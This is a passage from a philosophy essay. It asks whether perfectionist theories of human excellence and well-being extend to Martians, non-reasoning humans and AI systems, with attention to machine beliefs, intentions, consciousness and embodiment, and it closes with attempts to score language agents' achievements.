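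A possible compromise is that developing reason is good in this way only for beings, human or not, to which reason is essential. But suppose a drug could give a dog the physicist's powers of reasoning for a year. Reason isn't essential to dogs, since this one was a dog before it took the drug and would still be one after the drug wore off. If it worked out during that year why the tides follow the moon, the compromise would imply that its understanding wasn't good in the way the physicist's is. Someone who accepts the premise can say that the two are equally good. The difference also matters for machines, because it may be unclear what kind a machine belongs to, or whether it would still belong to that kind if engineers removed its ability to reason.

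If we accept the premise, human nature no longer explains why understanding is good. A perfectionist can look for some other nature that we share with Martians, or try to do without one.

### Responsible agents

For T. H. Green, any responsible agent counts as human, whatever its species. The contemporary philosopher David Brink explains Green's idea of responsibility by distinguishing a desire's strength from its authority. A small child who wants a second slice of cake thinks, at most, about how to get it. An adult may want the cake more than anything else at that moment and still ask whether she should eat it, which requires her to stand back from her appetite and consider what would be best for her on the whole. For Green and Brink, her good consists largely in developing and exercising this capacity.

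Brink (2019), in *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, classes Green with Aristotle and John Stuart Mill as "normative perfectionists". They ground the good in personality or agency, which Brink contrasts with the biological category of humanity. He defends them against Kant, who thought that perfectionists could offer only hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what someone wants. The advice to take an umbrella, for example, depends on wanting to stay dry. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to us regardless of what we want.

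If a perfectionist told the physicist to be a good specimen of *Homo sapiens*, she could reasonably ask why she should care. Brink thinks normative perfectionists can answer Kant by appealing to rational agency, which Kant himself connected with moral requirements. Presumably the idea is that anyone who asks what she has reason to do is already exercising the capacity that the requirements are based on. Brink even sees grounds for interpreting Kant as a normative perfectionist, and in *Perfect Freedom* (2024) he describes Green's conception of freedom as Kantian.

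Kant also believed that we should aim at our own perfection but at other people's happiness, not their perfection. Brink accepts some asymmetry of this sort and explains it by the importance of autonomy. A teacher can give a pupil books and encouragement, but if she makes all his decisions for him, he won't learn to make them himself. The same would be true of a Martian pupil.

Green's standard covers any responsible agent, whatever its ancestry or body. But it is harder to meet than Hurka's standard for practical rationality, which gives credit for carrying out a complex plan regardless of the goal. A machine that found ingenious ways to reach the goals its makers gave it, without evaluating whether they were worth pursuing, could score very highly on Hurka's standard, but on Green's view it would be more like the child with the cake.

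Dorsey objects that, on such a view, being human plays no part in explaining what is good. Brink can accept this, since he wants to replace the biological category. But a perfectionist who follows him can no longer rely on Hurka's method, because explanations of human behaviour show what is good for agents in general only to the extent that humans are typical agents.

Brink acknowledges another worry, that an ideal based on rational nature is empty or incomplete. The physicist can't work out from the advice to deliberate well whether to study the tides or breed rabbits. Brink thinks perfectionists can respond by explaining apparently different goods in terms of agency. For example, one might say that friendship is good partly because friends help each other think about how to live. It is harder to explain the good of a hot bath this way. Brink also considers a response that concedes more,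 in which perfectionists accept that there are several kinds of good and claim only that the perfectionist ones are important. Then the standard that covers every agent would measure only part of what is good in an agent's life.

Even if we are responsible agents, it doesn't follow that our good consists in exercising agency. We can blame a driver for running a red light because she was able to respond to reasons for stopping. This ability explains why she is responsible, but Dorsey sees no reason to think it also determines what is good for her. Green and Brink hold that responsible agents will value their own rational capacities. Dorsey replies that this would fit equally well with his own theory, on which the good depends on what people value.

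This objection is stronger against a theory of well-being than against a theory of excellence. A being who can govern its life by reasons seems to live an excellent life if it does so well, whether or not this benefits it. But we can also be excellent at holding our breath, and few people think that is worth much in itself, so Green and Brink still need to explain why excellence in deliberation is worth more.

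### Valuers

Dorsey's own theory, which he calls evaluative perfectionism, is that the good for any valuer is to flourish as a valuer. He is concerned with valuing things for one's own sake, as when someone values success in her career or a fine meal. People also value things for other reasons, as when someone wants museums to preserve the *Mona Lisa* because it is beautiful, but Dorsey doesn't think that valuing it well in itself benefits her.

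To flourish as a valuer, a person needs values that are coherent at any given time. They can change over the years. Dorsey, for example, valued a career as a trombonist when he was at school and a career as a philosopher later. It may also matter that she is well informed about what she values. If some things are worth valuing and others aren't, she needs to value the right ones. Someone who valued the suffering of small children, for example, might not be an excellent valuer, even if this fitted well with his other values. Dorsey doesn't take a position on whether some things are worth valuing and others aren't.

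To flourish, a person must also get what she values. If a man values being a father but never has children, he doesn't flourish in this respect, even if his values are sensible and coherent. Dorsey mentions a more permissive version, on which getting what one values contributes to flourishing but isn't necessary for it, but he prefers the stricter one.

On Dorsey's theory, how a valued thing comes about makes no difference to how well a person does, unless the person cares about that too. Dorsey imagines that he values listening to the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth and flourishes equally whether he goes to a concert or his spouse puts on the record, because he doesn't mind which. Hurka would judge some similar cases differently. If one person works out over ten years why the tides follow the moon, and another who also wants to know reads it in a textbook, Hurka credits the first with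 an important achievement. Dorsey's theory implies that they do equally well in this respect if neither cares how she finds out.

Evaluative perfectionists can explain why some things are good for us that other perfectionists struggle to account for. In a P. G. Wodehouse novel, Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. Dorsey thinks the afternoon was good for him, though it hardly developed his human nature. A traditional perfectionist could widen the account of human nature to include such pastimes, but might then have to include farming, which isn't good for people who have no interest in it. On Dorsey's theory, throwing cards is good for Bertie because he values it, and farming is good for those who value it.

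Dorsey gives two arguments for treating "valuer" as the category that determines our good. The first is that valuing something for your own sake is closely connected with your own good, in a way that being responsible for your actions is not. The second relies on Peter Railton's claim that anything good for a person must be at least somewhat attractive to her if she were rational and aware. For example, if a woman loathed her important position in her community, and would still loathe it after careful thought, it would be strange to tell her that her life was going wonderfully because she held it.

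These arguments provide some of the connection with the good that seemed to be missing from Green's theory, but they support a weaker conclusion than Dorsey's. Someone could hold that knowledge is good for people only if they value it, and that when they do, the knowledge itself benefits them. This view would satisfy Railton's condition without making flourishing as a valuer the whole of a person's good.

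Dorsey's standard covers any valuer, so the human and the Neanderthal in the same laboratory have the same kind of good. It would also cover a machine that valued things for its own sake. A machine that discovered all the laws of physics but valued nothing in this way would gain nothing from its discoveries. Evaluative perfectionism is a theory of well-being, so it doesn't settle whether the discoveries would be excellent or good in themselves.

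Antti Kauppinen summarises a related theory in abstracts on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Kitcher's essay. He replaces human nature with "subjective nature", the capacities whose functioning defines who we are, and holds that we flourish when we exercise these capacities successfully by their own standards. He uses this to explain why it would be bad to be thoroughly deceived about the world, as in *The Truman Show*, even if the deception never made us unhappy or spoiled our plans. The theory may also explain how the detective who reasoned well from planted evidence fell short. If forming beliefs is one of the capacities that define us, and the standard for belief is knowledge, he failed by that standard.

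### Rational animals of every shape

Another way to reach a shared standard is to apply the word "human" to every rational animal. In *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, Oderberg (2014) defends this use of the word against transhumanists who think technology could produce a new species superior to ours. He is discussing how to classify species, not the good life. But if he is right, a theory that covers only humans also covers any rational animals we would not ordinarily call human.

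Oderberg classifies organisms by their structure, appearance and characteristic functions. He thinks genes matter only because of what they do. If two horses had almost no genes in common but were alike in every other way, he would see no reason to put them in different species. He also rejects classification by ancestry, pointing out that chemists don't classify helium by how it formed after the Big Bang.

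Oderberg argues that by these criteria a human being is a rational animal, as the Aristotelian tradition has long held. Most philosophers since Locke have thought that a human must also have a certain kind of body. Locke discussed a parrot that could hold an intelligent conversation, and thought it would be a person but not a man. Oderberg says it would be a human being who looked like a parrot.

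Oderberg's reason is that all rational animals share what matters most about how they live. Because they are rational, they can think abstractly, which he argues requires language and lets them plan their lives, wonder about the world and understand moral norms. As animals, they also take in nourishment, maintain their bodies and sense their surroundings. He imagines an alien called Glog, which has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a body made of clay. It breathes helium and communicates by microwave pulses. We might need special equipment to talk to Glog, but Oderberg sees no reason in principle why we couldn't. He concludes that Glog is human and differs from us as a Great Dane differs from a Chihuahua.

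The beings that transhumanists hope to create would be much more like us than Glog is. They would know more, live longer or be stronger, but Oderberg holds that no difference of degree can create a new species. A being superior to us in kind would have to be either rational without being an animal, as angels are supposed to be, or God, who knows everything and so never has to reason from one thing to another. Oderberg concludes that no embodied species could be truly superhuman.

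The weakest part of the argument is the claim that two rational animals must belong to the same species. Whales and bats share everything that makes them mammals, but they are not the same species in the ordinary sense. Glog and the physicist could likewise belong to different species of rational animal. Oderberg uses "species" for natural kinds at every level, including mammals, so he needs a reason to think that rational animals don't divide into further species. Glog's ability to talk to us doesn't seem to be enough.

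A perfectionist might not need this part of the argument, because a standard based on being a rational animal would cover Glog whether or not we called it human. But the word "human" would then add nothing to the perfectionist's theory, as Dorsey said of Green's.

Oderberg discusses machines only in a footnote about "uploads", people whose minds have been transferred to a computer. He is sceptical of the idea, but argues that an upload who was really a person would need some kind of body to perceive, feel and act. Such a body would have the basic features of any animal's body, whatever its material, so the upload would still be one of us. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a robot with senses and feelings.

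It is less clear that Oderberg's argument applies to a program in a data centre that only receives and sends text. The program isn't a spirit, since it depends on physical hardware. But it doesn't eat, grow or reproduce, and it has no senses of the ordinary kind, so by Oderberg's description it isn't an animal. If the program can reason, it is a kind of rational being that his argument doesn't allow for. He could deny that it reasons, because he holds that even basic mental operations need data from perceptual organs, though that raises the separate question of what a machine needs to have beliefs. If he can't rule out such a machine, his argument doesn't show that it would be human, or that it couldn't be superior to us in kind.

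### Humans who cannot reason

A standard based on rationality may extend to Martians, but it seems to leave out some humans. Newborn babies don't deliberate about their desires, and the child with a severe brain abnormality may never do so. Thompson can say that this child lacks something characteristic of her kind, but a perfectionist who drops the category "human" can't appeal to the child's species to explain what is missing from her life.

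Dorsey accepts that a newborn isn't a valuer. He thinks another category determines what is good for babies, perhaps "infant" or "developing valuer", and says it would be odd to judge a baby's good by the standards for an adult. He leaves open which category applies to his cat, but suggests predator, domestic animal or a being that can feel pleasure. Using other categories avoids the result that nothing is good for babies, but it means his single standard covers only valuers.

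If the standard measures excellence, a perfectionist can accept that a newborn has very little knowledge and no achievements. This would be disturbing if it meant that the newborn mattered less, especially since some apes might score higher than some humans. But we don't usually think that a doctor should treat a Nobel laureate before a shopkeeper because the laureate knows more. A perfectionist can hold that excellence is good without making it the basis of anyone's right to receive care. They then need another principle to explain why the newborn has that right, so they must give up Hurka's earlier hope that excellence could be the basis of all moral claims.

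Eden Lin thinks the case of newborns shows that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that has well-being, a thesis he defends in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). He argues that the differences between people and dogs, for example, don't support having more than one theory, though he admits it is natural to expect different theories for them. If he is right, a Martian's well-being depends on the same things as ours.

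Lin's argument in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* bears directly on Dorsey's position. Lin calls a theory sophisticated if it applies only to beings with sophisticated psychological capacities. No such theory can be true of newborns. Suppose one were true of adults, and consider a baby who is warm, well fed and content, and whose well-being is very high according to the simpler theory that applies to babies. One day he acquires the capacity that the adult theory requires, and nothing else in his life changes. If he doesn't yet have anything that counts as good on the adult theory, his well-being drops to zero or below. Lin finds it implausible that gaining a capacity could do this by itself, and concludes that a simple theory must be true of adults as well.

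Dorsey could reply that a child who becomes able to value things will probably start by valuing warmth and food, which he already has, so his well-being needn't fall. This may be what usually happens, but Lin needs only one possible child who gains the capacity before he values anything he has. Dorsey could add that a child passes gradually from one category to the next, so his well-being would fall slowly instead of suddenly. But it would still be odd for the child to become worse off merely because he was developing.

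Perfectionists might try to accept Lin's thesis in their own terms. Fletcher notes that they could look for a common, abstract recipe for what is good for any entity, such as "flourish as the kind of thing you are". The theory would then be the same for babies, adults and cats, although it would recommend different lives. But if a baby moves from one category to another when he acquires a new capacity, that move alone could still lower his well-being.

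Lin's thesis therefore supports a standard that covers all species but counts against basing it on reason. Hedonism, for example, could be true of babies, dogs and Martians alike, since it requires only that they can feel pleasure. His argument has less force against a theory of excellence. A newborn's knowledge and achievements start at or near zero, so the child has no high score to lose when he becomes able to reason. The child may also have had some physical perfection all along, and he still has it.

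Lin's thesis also does not imply that a machine has any well-being. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* distinguishes what makes someone better or worse off from what makes it possible for something to be better or worse off at all. It defends the view that all and only conscious beings have well-being. Someone could accept both this view and Lin's thesis, and conclude that a machine without consciousness has no well-being even if it knows more than we do.

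### Knowledge and achievement without human nature

Hurka now thinks it is best to value knowledge and achievement on their own, without looking for a nature that explains why they are good. In his memoir, he says that he still finds the idea of basing the good on human nature intuitively appealing, and that he stands by the account of knowledge and achievement in *Perfectionism*.

This is partly because he doubts whether our best explanations of human behaviour pick out the right properties, but he has also come to distrust a whole style of moral theory. He calls a theory foundational if it tries to justify our moral judgements by relating them to a different and supposedly deeper subject. A structural theory connects the judgements with more general principles about the same subject. For example, we can explain parents' special duties to their children by saying that people in certain relationships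 have special duties to one another. This won't convince someone who denies that such duties exist, but it shows what the duty to one's children has in common with others and leads us to ask which relationships matter.

Hurka's main example of a foundational theory is the modern Aristotelian view that we should promote other people's happiness because being benevolent is part of our own flourishing. Many defenders of this view explain flourishing in terms of rationality. Hurka objects that a malicious plan can be just as rational as a benevolent one, unless being rational already includes following a principle such as "promote others' happiness", in which case the theory assumes what it was supposed to prove. He also thinks the theory gives the wrong reason for benevolence. In his view, the ultimate reason to visit a lonely neighbour is that it makes her life better, not yours.

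He regards his earlier theory as largely foundational. He objects that ideas about human nature are fairly distant from what we ordinarily think about the value of understanding or achievement. If someone asked the physicist why understanding the tides was worthwhile, she would probably talk about seeing how the moon's gravity explains many things that had seemed unrelated. She would be unlikely to mention what is essential to her species.

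If human nature doesn't explain why knowledge is good, something else may have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't require objective-goods perfectionists to give a complete list of goods. But unless they can say what makes the listed goods worth pursuing, it is unclear how they could argue with someone who added collecting bottle tops or left out knowledge.

Hurka can give a partial answer. Knowledge and achievement are good for similar reasons, because both rationally connect a mind to the world. His measures of extent and dominance explain why some knowledge is better than other knowledge. Virtue is also connected to these goods, because Hurka takes it to consist partly in loving what is good. If knowledge is good, pursuing it for its own sake is also good.

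Hurka has no further explanation of why a rational connection with the world is good. Human-nature perfectionists are not obviously better off, because they can't easily say why developing an essence is good. Both views rest on a principle that we have to accept or reject on its own merits. But many people already believe that understanding the world is good, whereas few have any view about the value of developing essential properties until they study philosophy.

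Perfectionism doesn't automatically extend to other beings once it is no longer based on human nature. Objective-goods perfectionists often present their lists as accounts of the human good, and John Rawls described perfectionism as concerned with human excellence in art, science and culture. A perfectionist could consistently say that knowledge is good in itself, but only when humans have it. Someone who reads Hurka's original theory literally could explain this limit by appealing to human nature, but Hurka has since given up that explanation, so the limit needs a new one.

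The structural approach also lets us extend the list. Hurka remarks that people who value human pleasure can come to value animal pleasure by analogy. The same reasoning seems to apply to the Martian's knowledge, because it has the features that made the physicist's knowledge good. The Martian's beliefs are true, they rest on evidence, and some of them explain others. Anyone who rejects the analogy has to point to a difference that matters. They could say, for instance, that knowledge is good only in a being who cares about it. But a Martian could care about the tides as much as the physicist does, and many humans don't care about them at all.

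## Whether an AI could have the properties, and how it would score

A Martian physicist is alive, forms beliefs and intentions, and presumably has experiences and some kind of body. A computer program might lack all of these, and so might get no credit on Hurka's theory even if the theory covers rational beings of every species. A program that does have a mind might get credit for it but still score badly because it has no body.

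### Does reason presuppose life?

Hurka's condition about life can be read strictly, to mean that only living things could have the property, or more loosely, to mean that humans have the property through being alive.

Hurka's wording gives some support to both readings. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) quotes him as settling on the essential properties that "humans could not have if they were not living". This fits the looser reading, because it mentions only humans. But Hurka adds that such properties presuppose life, or are "necessarily distinctive of living things". This fits the stricter reading, because a property is necessarily distinctive of living things only if no lifeless thing could have it.

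On the strict reading, if a lifeless machine that reasons is even possible, reason would not be part of human nature. The physicist would be just as clever, but coming to understand the tides would not develop her nature in Hurka's sense. This conclusion follows from the words "necessarily distinctive", though Mogensen does not draw it and Hurka can't have intended it.

The properties left in human nature would be mostly bodily, because digesting food and healing wounds more plausibly require life than reasoning does. Hurka ranks physical perfection below theoretical and practical perfection, but on the strict reading it might be the only kind left.

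A defender of the strict reading could deny that anything lifeless could reason. This would keep reason in human nature, but only by ruling out rational machines. So the machine gets no credit whether or not machines can reason, and the value of the physicist's understanding depends on a seemingly unrelated dispute about computers.

The looser reading also has a problem. If reason is essential to humans, and humans can reason only while they are alive, then nothing could be human without being alive. It follows trivially that no human could have any property, even occupying space, without being alive, so the condition excludes nothing. Hurka instead needs a claim about why humans have a property. Humans occupy space because they are material objects, as stones are, but they breathe and think because their living organs work in a certain way. A thinking machine would not refute this claim,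 since it may think for some other reason.

In a harder case, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts while she goes on studying the tides. If she ends up human but no longer alive, human reason doesn't depend on life. Hurka could reply that she stopped being human during the operations.

Even if reason stays in our nature, a machine may have no nature of its own to develop. Mogensen asks whether Artemis, an agent who may be an alien or a robot, could have the good of fulfilling her nature. If only living things have natures of the relevant kind, a robot could not. He finds the same restriction in Richard Kraut, who calls flourishing "a biological phenomenon". The restriction would count against a machine if each being's good is to develop its own nature, but it doesn't matter to a perfectionist who values reason wherever it occurs. Mogensen also notes that if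 fulfilling one's nature is good only because of some deeper value, Artemis might have that value in another form.

The condition about life was meant to exclude trivial properties such as occupying space, but a condition about agency would exclude them equally well. Reason would meet the agency condition, whether in humans or machines, but digestion would not, because plants take in nourishment without being agents. The appeal to life therefore keeps physical perfection in Hurka's theory, but it also makes the theory harder to apply to machines.

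### Beliefs

A machine needs beliefs to have any theoretical rationality. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems already have beliefs. They discuss language agents, which combine a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) with files that store observations, goals and plans.

Their main example is a group of agents that researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023. The agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. The system records each agent's experiences as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model rates the importance of these memories, selects those relevant to the agent's situation, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day.

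Whether such an agent believes anything depends on what belief is. According to dispositionalists, to believe that the café is open is to have the right tendencies, such as saying that it is open and going there for coffee. An agent with the sentence "The café is open" in its memory stream has tendencies like these. Interpretationists hold that a being has whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour rational, and we can interpret the agent's behaviour in this way. Representationalists say that a belief is an inner representation with content and the right causal powers. The sentences in the memory stream have content, because they are in English, and they help to determine what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on all three views.

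Some dispositionalists would disagree, because they count dispositions to have experiences as part of belief. Someone who believes that the café is open will feel surprised to find it shut, but the agent may feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set this version aside because fewer philosophers have defended it, which is a reason to give it less attention but doesn't show that it is false.

One might also doubt that English sentences in a file are the agent's own thoughts. A shopping list has content and causes you to buy milk, but it doesn't believe that you need milk. The memory stream does much more than a list, since its sentences combine to produce conclusions and plans. Even so, the words may mean something only because people use them. Mogensen describes a view on which all mental content derives from conscious states. If that is right, an agent that isn't conscious has no beliefs,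 however sensibly it behaves. He also reports the usual objection, that cognitive scientists explain much of what people do by representations that have no connection with consciousness.

Another doubt is whether an AI could know anything. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires outright belief, and you can think it 70 per cent likely that a café is open without believing outright that it is. Mogensen points out that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence. She would then know nothing unless, as Sarah Moss argues, degrees of confidence can themselves be knowledge. The agents in Smallville seem to avoid this problem because their memory stream contains statements with no degree of confidence attached. If a being like Artemis has only degrees of confidence, Hurka could extend to them the partial credit he already gives justified false beliefs. It would be strange to give her no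 credit for being 99 per cent confident, on excellent evidence, that the tides follow the moon.

But a good score requires more than having beliefs. Hurka gives a thermometer no credit for its accuracy, because it doesn't respond to evidence as a reason for belief. An agent that records that the café is open after observing customers inside seems to do better. If it also concludes that the owner has recovered from her illness, and drops that conclusion on learning that her sister is running the café, its behavior is hard to describe without mentioning evidence. An agent would have much weaker grounds for believing that the café is open if its developers had typed that into its backstory.

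### Intentions

Practical rationality requires intentions, which are more than desires. You can want to spend this afternoon at the beach and also want to spend it finishing a paper, but you can't sensibly intend both. Once you intend to finish the paper, you start working out what you need to do first.

One Smallville agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that it met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its planning. They think it would be very difficult to explain this behaviour without mentioning the goal. The agent's plan also plays much the same role as an intention, because it determines what the agent does next, though the agent can revise it when something unexpected happens.

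But a reliable tendency to bring something about may not amount to having a reason to do it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio that is off, though he doesn't enjoy doing this or think any good will come of it. His disposition helps explain what he does, but it doesn't show why he would see any point in doing it. Mogensen thinks the missing element could be either a judgement that something is worth doing or a feeling of attraction towards it. An agent that planned a party only because its backstory mentioned one might be like the radio man. The Smallville agents do draw conclusions about their own values, but that doesn't settle whether these are real judgements or only sentences of the kind people write about their values.

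How easily a being scores well on Hurka's measure depends partly on what counts as an intention. Suppose the radio man makes an elaborate plan to travel round the world switching on radios, and carries it out. His goal is no more trivial than getting a ball into a hole, so a purely formal measure would give him a high score. Someone who finds that absurd could say that he has no real intentions, because he sees no point in what he is doing, whereas a golfer sees some point in golf. If intentions require seeing a point in one's goals, a machine must be able to evaluate its goals, to some degree, before it can achieve anything.

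Mogensen stipulates that Artemis has this capacity. She can reflect rationally, form reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing and act on them. He also stipulates that she has the right history, so that, for example, nobody has bypassed her control over her own mind to give her values she can't shed. An AI whose developers trained it to have certain goals might fail this condition. It could then fall short of T. H. Green's ideal of a responsible agent, although it would still earn credit on Hurka's measure for pursuing those goals well. People don't choose their upbringing either, so the objection depends on whether the AI can later examine its goals and give them up.

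### Consciousness

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent could have well-being even if it had no conscious experiences. They begin with a man whose friends secretly despise him. His life may be much worse than he thinks, even though his experiences are as pleasant as if his friends liked him. So someone's well-being doesn't depend only on their experiences. A being without experiences could still have knowledge, achievements and satisfied desires. If these are the kinds of things that benefit a being, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no reason to deny that it has well-being.

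Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that acts exactly like an ordinary human but has no experiences. Someone who thinks that well-being requires consciousness must say that the being's successes do it no good. It's hard to believe that they would begin to benefit it if it acquired a single experience, of an unchanging white visual field. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a constant mild pleasure, unrelated to anything the being did, would also make no difference to whether its successes benefit it.

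Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, grants for the sake of argument that an unconscious system could have goods such as knowledge, but denies that they would make it better off. Health is plausibly a good, and an orchid can be healthy, but he doesn't think the orchid has well-being. The white visual field makes no difference, in his view, because well-being requires experiences that feel good or bad. He accepts that constant mild pleasure would give the being some well-being, but says its achievements still wouldn't contribute, because they would be unconnected to the pleasure. If an AI wanted to help us and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, he thinks we would judge that its success made it better off.

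Veit explains the two cases at least as well as his opponents do. But even if he is completely right, an unconscious machine wouldn't necessarily score zero on Hurka's theory. Veit holds that there must be a conscious subject for whom the knowledge is good. Hurka thinks knowledge can be simply good, whether or not it is good "for" anyone. He could agree that the machine gains nothing from understanding the tides and still think the understanding excellent, just as he could praise the doctor in the plague city for work that made her life worse for her.

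Mogensen argues that nothing can be good for a being that has no feelings about anything, so well-being requires a capacity for emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Artemis lacks this capacity, though she can judge what to do and act accordingly. Mogensen adds that if achievement requires effort, as Gwen Bradford holds, Artemis may be unable to achieve anything, because making an effort plausibly involves some unpleasant feeling. Hurka counts a virtuoso's effortless performance as an achievement, so he can count Artemis's successes as achievements too.

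A perfectionist might want to require consciousness for excellence as well. Many people would doubt that a universe containing only an unconscious machine doing physics was any better than an empty one. They might say the real reason thermometers hardly make the world better is that they aren't conscious. Hurka's explanation is that they aren't rational. Both explanations fit thermometers, and they differ only for a being that reasons without being conscious, which is the case in dispute.

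The physicist still knows why the tides follow the moon when she is in a dreamless sleep, so a being can have knowledge without being conscious at the time. If consciousness is required at all, perhaps the being only has to be capable of it. Veit defends a similar view of well-being. In his example, scientists use a scanner and a printer to make a duplicate of a human, keep it frozen and kill it five years later without ever waking it. He thinks the duplicate would be the kind of being that can have well-being, but that its well-being would be zero. If the scientists copied the physicist, her duplicate might also seem to have her knowledge. But it would never have used the law of gravitation to explain anything, so on Hurka's measure the law would have no dominance in its mind. A trained AI model that its developers stored and never ran would be in much the same position.

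A more serious worry for Hurka is that knowledge may require consciousness. Mogensen suggests that when you see snow covering the garden, what the experience is like is part of what justifies you in believing that it has snowed. People with blindsight can reliably detect objects in part of their visual field when asked to guess, although they have no visual experience of them. They don't seem justified in believing that the objects are there. Mogensen is inclined to think that every belief we don't infer from other beliefs gets its justification from some conscious state that presents it as true. If he is right, an unconscious machine has no justified beliefs, and therefore no knowledge.

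Philosophers who think that justification depends on reliability can resist this, because a machine can be reliable without being conscious. But Hurka gave up that reply when he dismissed the thermometer. Mogensen suggests a compromise, on which reliability determines whether a belief is justified and consciousness determines whether a person is justified in holding it. This doesn't help the machine much, since Hurka values a mind that responds to its reasons. The best reply is probably that the machine does respond to its reasons. If it gives up a theory when measurements count against it, and can say which measurements and why they matter, it is in a very different position from a blindsight patient making a guess. Mogensen himself calls the general claim about justification a good deal more controversial than the claim about perception.

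It may also be that any machine that reasons well enough is conscious. According to global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to many specialised parts of the mind. According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind represents it. Mogensen thinks that governing one's own life by reasons plausibly requires something of either sort, since a person has to bring information together and reflect on her own beliefs and desires. He has doubts about both arguments. For instance, a mind might have a single coherent point of view without specialised parts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the memory stream in Smallville may already meet the workspace condition. If these theories are correct, a consciousness requirement might exclude few of the machines that would otherwise score well.

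### No body

A program in a data centre has no physical perfection. Hurka uses the term for the functioning of a living body, so fast processors and a perfectly working cooling system don't count. How much this matters depends on how a perfectionist combines the scores.

The woman with a balanced life scores (6, 6, 6) for theoretical, practical and physical perfection. The machine scores zero for physical perfection. Assuming its other two scores are equal, the table shows how high they would have to be under each rule for it to do better than she does. None of these rules is Hurka's own.

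| Rule for combining the scores | The woman's total | What the machine needs on each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 18 | More than 9 |
| Add them, with the body counting half | 15 | More than 7.5 |
| Add their square roots | About 7.3 | More than 13.5 |
| Add their square roots, with the body counting half | About 6.1 | More than about 9.4 |
| Multiply them | 216 | No score is enough |

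So the machine can make up for having no body under all the methods except multiplication, and it never needs much more than twice the woman's intellectual and practical scores to do so. When the scores are multiplied, its total is zero even if it understands the whole of physics. The same is true of a scientist whose illness has reduced her physical score to zero.

Hurka's preference for balance implies that a little physical perfection would be worth much more to the machine than another theorem, but not that a life without any physical perfection has no value. Hurka (2019) similarly asks whether sufficiently impressive knowledge or achievement could make up for having no pleasure. That question also arises for a machine without feelings if we use his later list of goods, which includes pleasure but not physical perfection.

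A perfectionist who thinks that the body matters should probably give the machine a zero for physical perfection. The alternative is to average each being's scores over only the perfections it is capable of having, just as a student who never took chemistry has no mark in it rather than a failing one. But suppose that a machine had a feeble living body and scored (12, 12, 3), for an average of 9. If it lost its body completely and we stopped counting physical perfection, its average would rise to 12, and it is hard to believe that a being could become more excellent just by losing a capacity. A perfectionist who bases the standard on reason alone can leave the body out for everyone, so the machine's lack of one would not lower its score.

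### Attempting a score

Suppose that a machine has beliefs and intentions, and that it can have them without being conscious. The agent that planned the Valentine's party is far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, but it is a useful first example because we can list its goals. Imagine there were ten other residents, the agent invited each one and asked what they would like to do, and the party took place. On Hurka's simplest scheme, the party scores 21 and the twenty smaller goals score 1 each, for a total of 41. But Hurka gives little value to repeating nearly the same action. If we count all the invitations as one goal and all the questions as another, the total falls to 5.

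Larger projects raise the same problem. Suppose a team of AI agents translates a huge program into another programming language, and the new version passes all the old tests. The tests show that the agents succeeded, but not how complex their plan was. They may have translated thousands of files in the same routine way, like the worker on the assembly line, or they may have had to redesign parts of the program that depended on one another. It also matters whether any one agent pursued the whole project. If each agent translated one file and knew nothing of the rest, no agent had a long hierarchy of goals, even though the finished program looks as if one did.

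Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. For example, testers might give a model many tasks that would each take a skilled human 16 hours and find that it completes half of them.

This would be better evidence of practical rationality than a single success, because the model has to succeed across many tasks. Its successes would still count if it failed the other half, just as a sprinter's win counts even if she was unlikely to win. But the test measures how long a human would take, and time is only a rough guide to the structure of a plan. Checking similar entries in a spreadsheet for two days involves fewer kinds of goal than repairing a complicated machine for an hour. Sixteen hours is also short compared with the time it takes to open a restaurant, and even shorter compared with the lifelong projects Hurka values most. But if the testers set no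 tasks longer than that, we couldn't infer that the model was incapable of longer projects.

Mathematics is a useful example of theoretical rationality because a computer can check some of the results. Suppose a model writes 700 manuscripts, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a theorem's formal statement is true. People still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the theorem is interesting. Truth is only one of Hurka's conditions for knowledge. The model must also believe the theorem because of its grounds for it. The proof is some evidence that it does, since the proof consists of those grounds. The proof would be weaker evidence of this if the model had generated thousands of candidates at random and kept whichever one the computer accepted.

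We can infer very little about the score from the number of manuscripts. Suppose that each contains one new truth and that the model knows them all. If the truths are unrelated, the total is 700 on the simple scheme. If one of them explains all the others, it is 1,399. If they form a single chain, each explaining the next, it is 245,350. Hurka's refinements would reduce the last figure, and since all the truths are mathematical, he would also give less credit for those of the same kind as others. A perfectionist can't choose between these totals without knowing how the results are connected in the model's mind.

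Lean can't settle this either, because a proof may show that a theorem is true without explaining why. A computer can prove a claim about a thousand cases by checking each one, and a mathematician who reads the proof may still wonder what the cases have in common. Also, if the model wrote each manuscript in a separate run, with no memory of the others, there may have been no single mind in which one result explained another.

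We could find out more by changing one thing and watching what else changes. If a model uses one theorem to explain others, it should become less confident of those others when it learns that the theorem is false, and keep its other beliefs. It should also be able to apply the theorem to a new case. If an agent pursues one goal as a means to another, it should look for a different means when the first is blocked, and stop pursuing the means if someone else has already achieved the end. These tests would provide most of what Hurka's measure needs, by showing whether the machine's correct answers belong to an organised body of knowledge and whether its successful actions belong to a plan. They wouldn't show that the machine was conscious.

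## Whether an AI's excellence could outweigh ours

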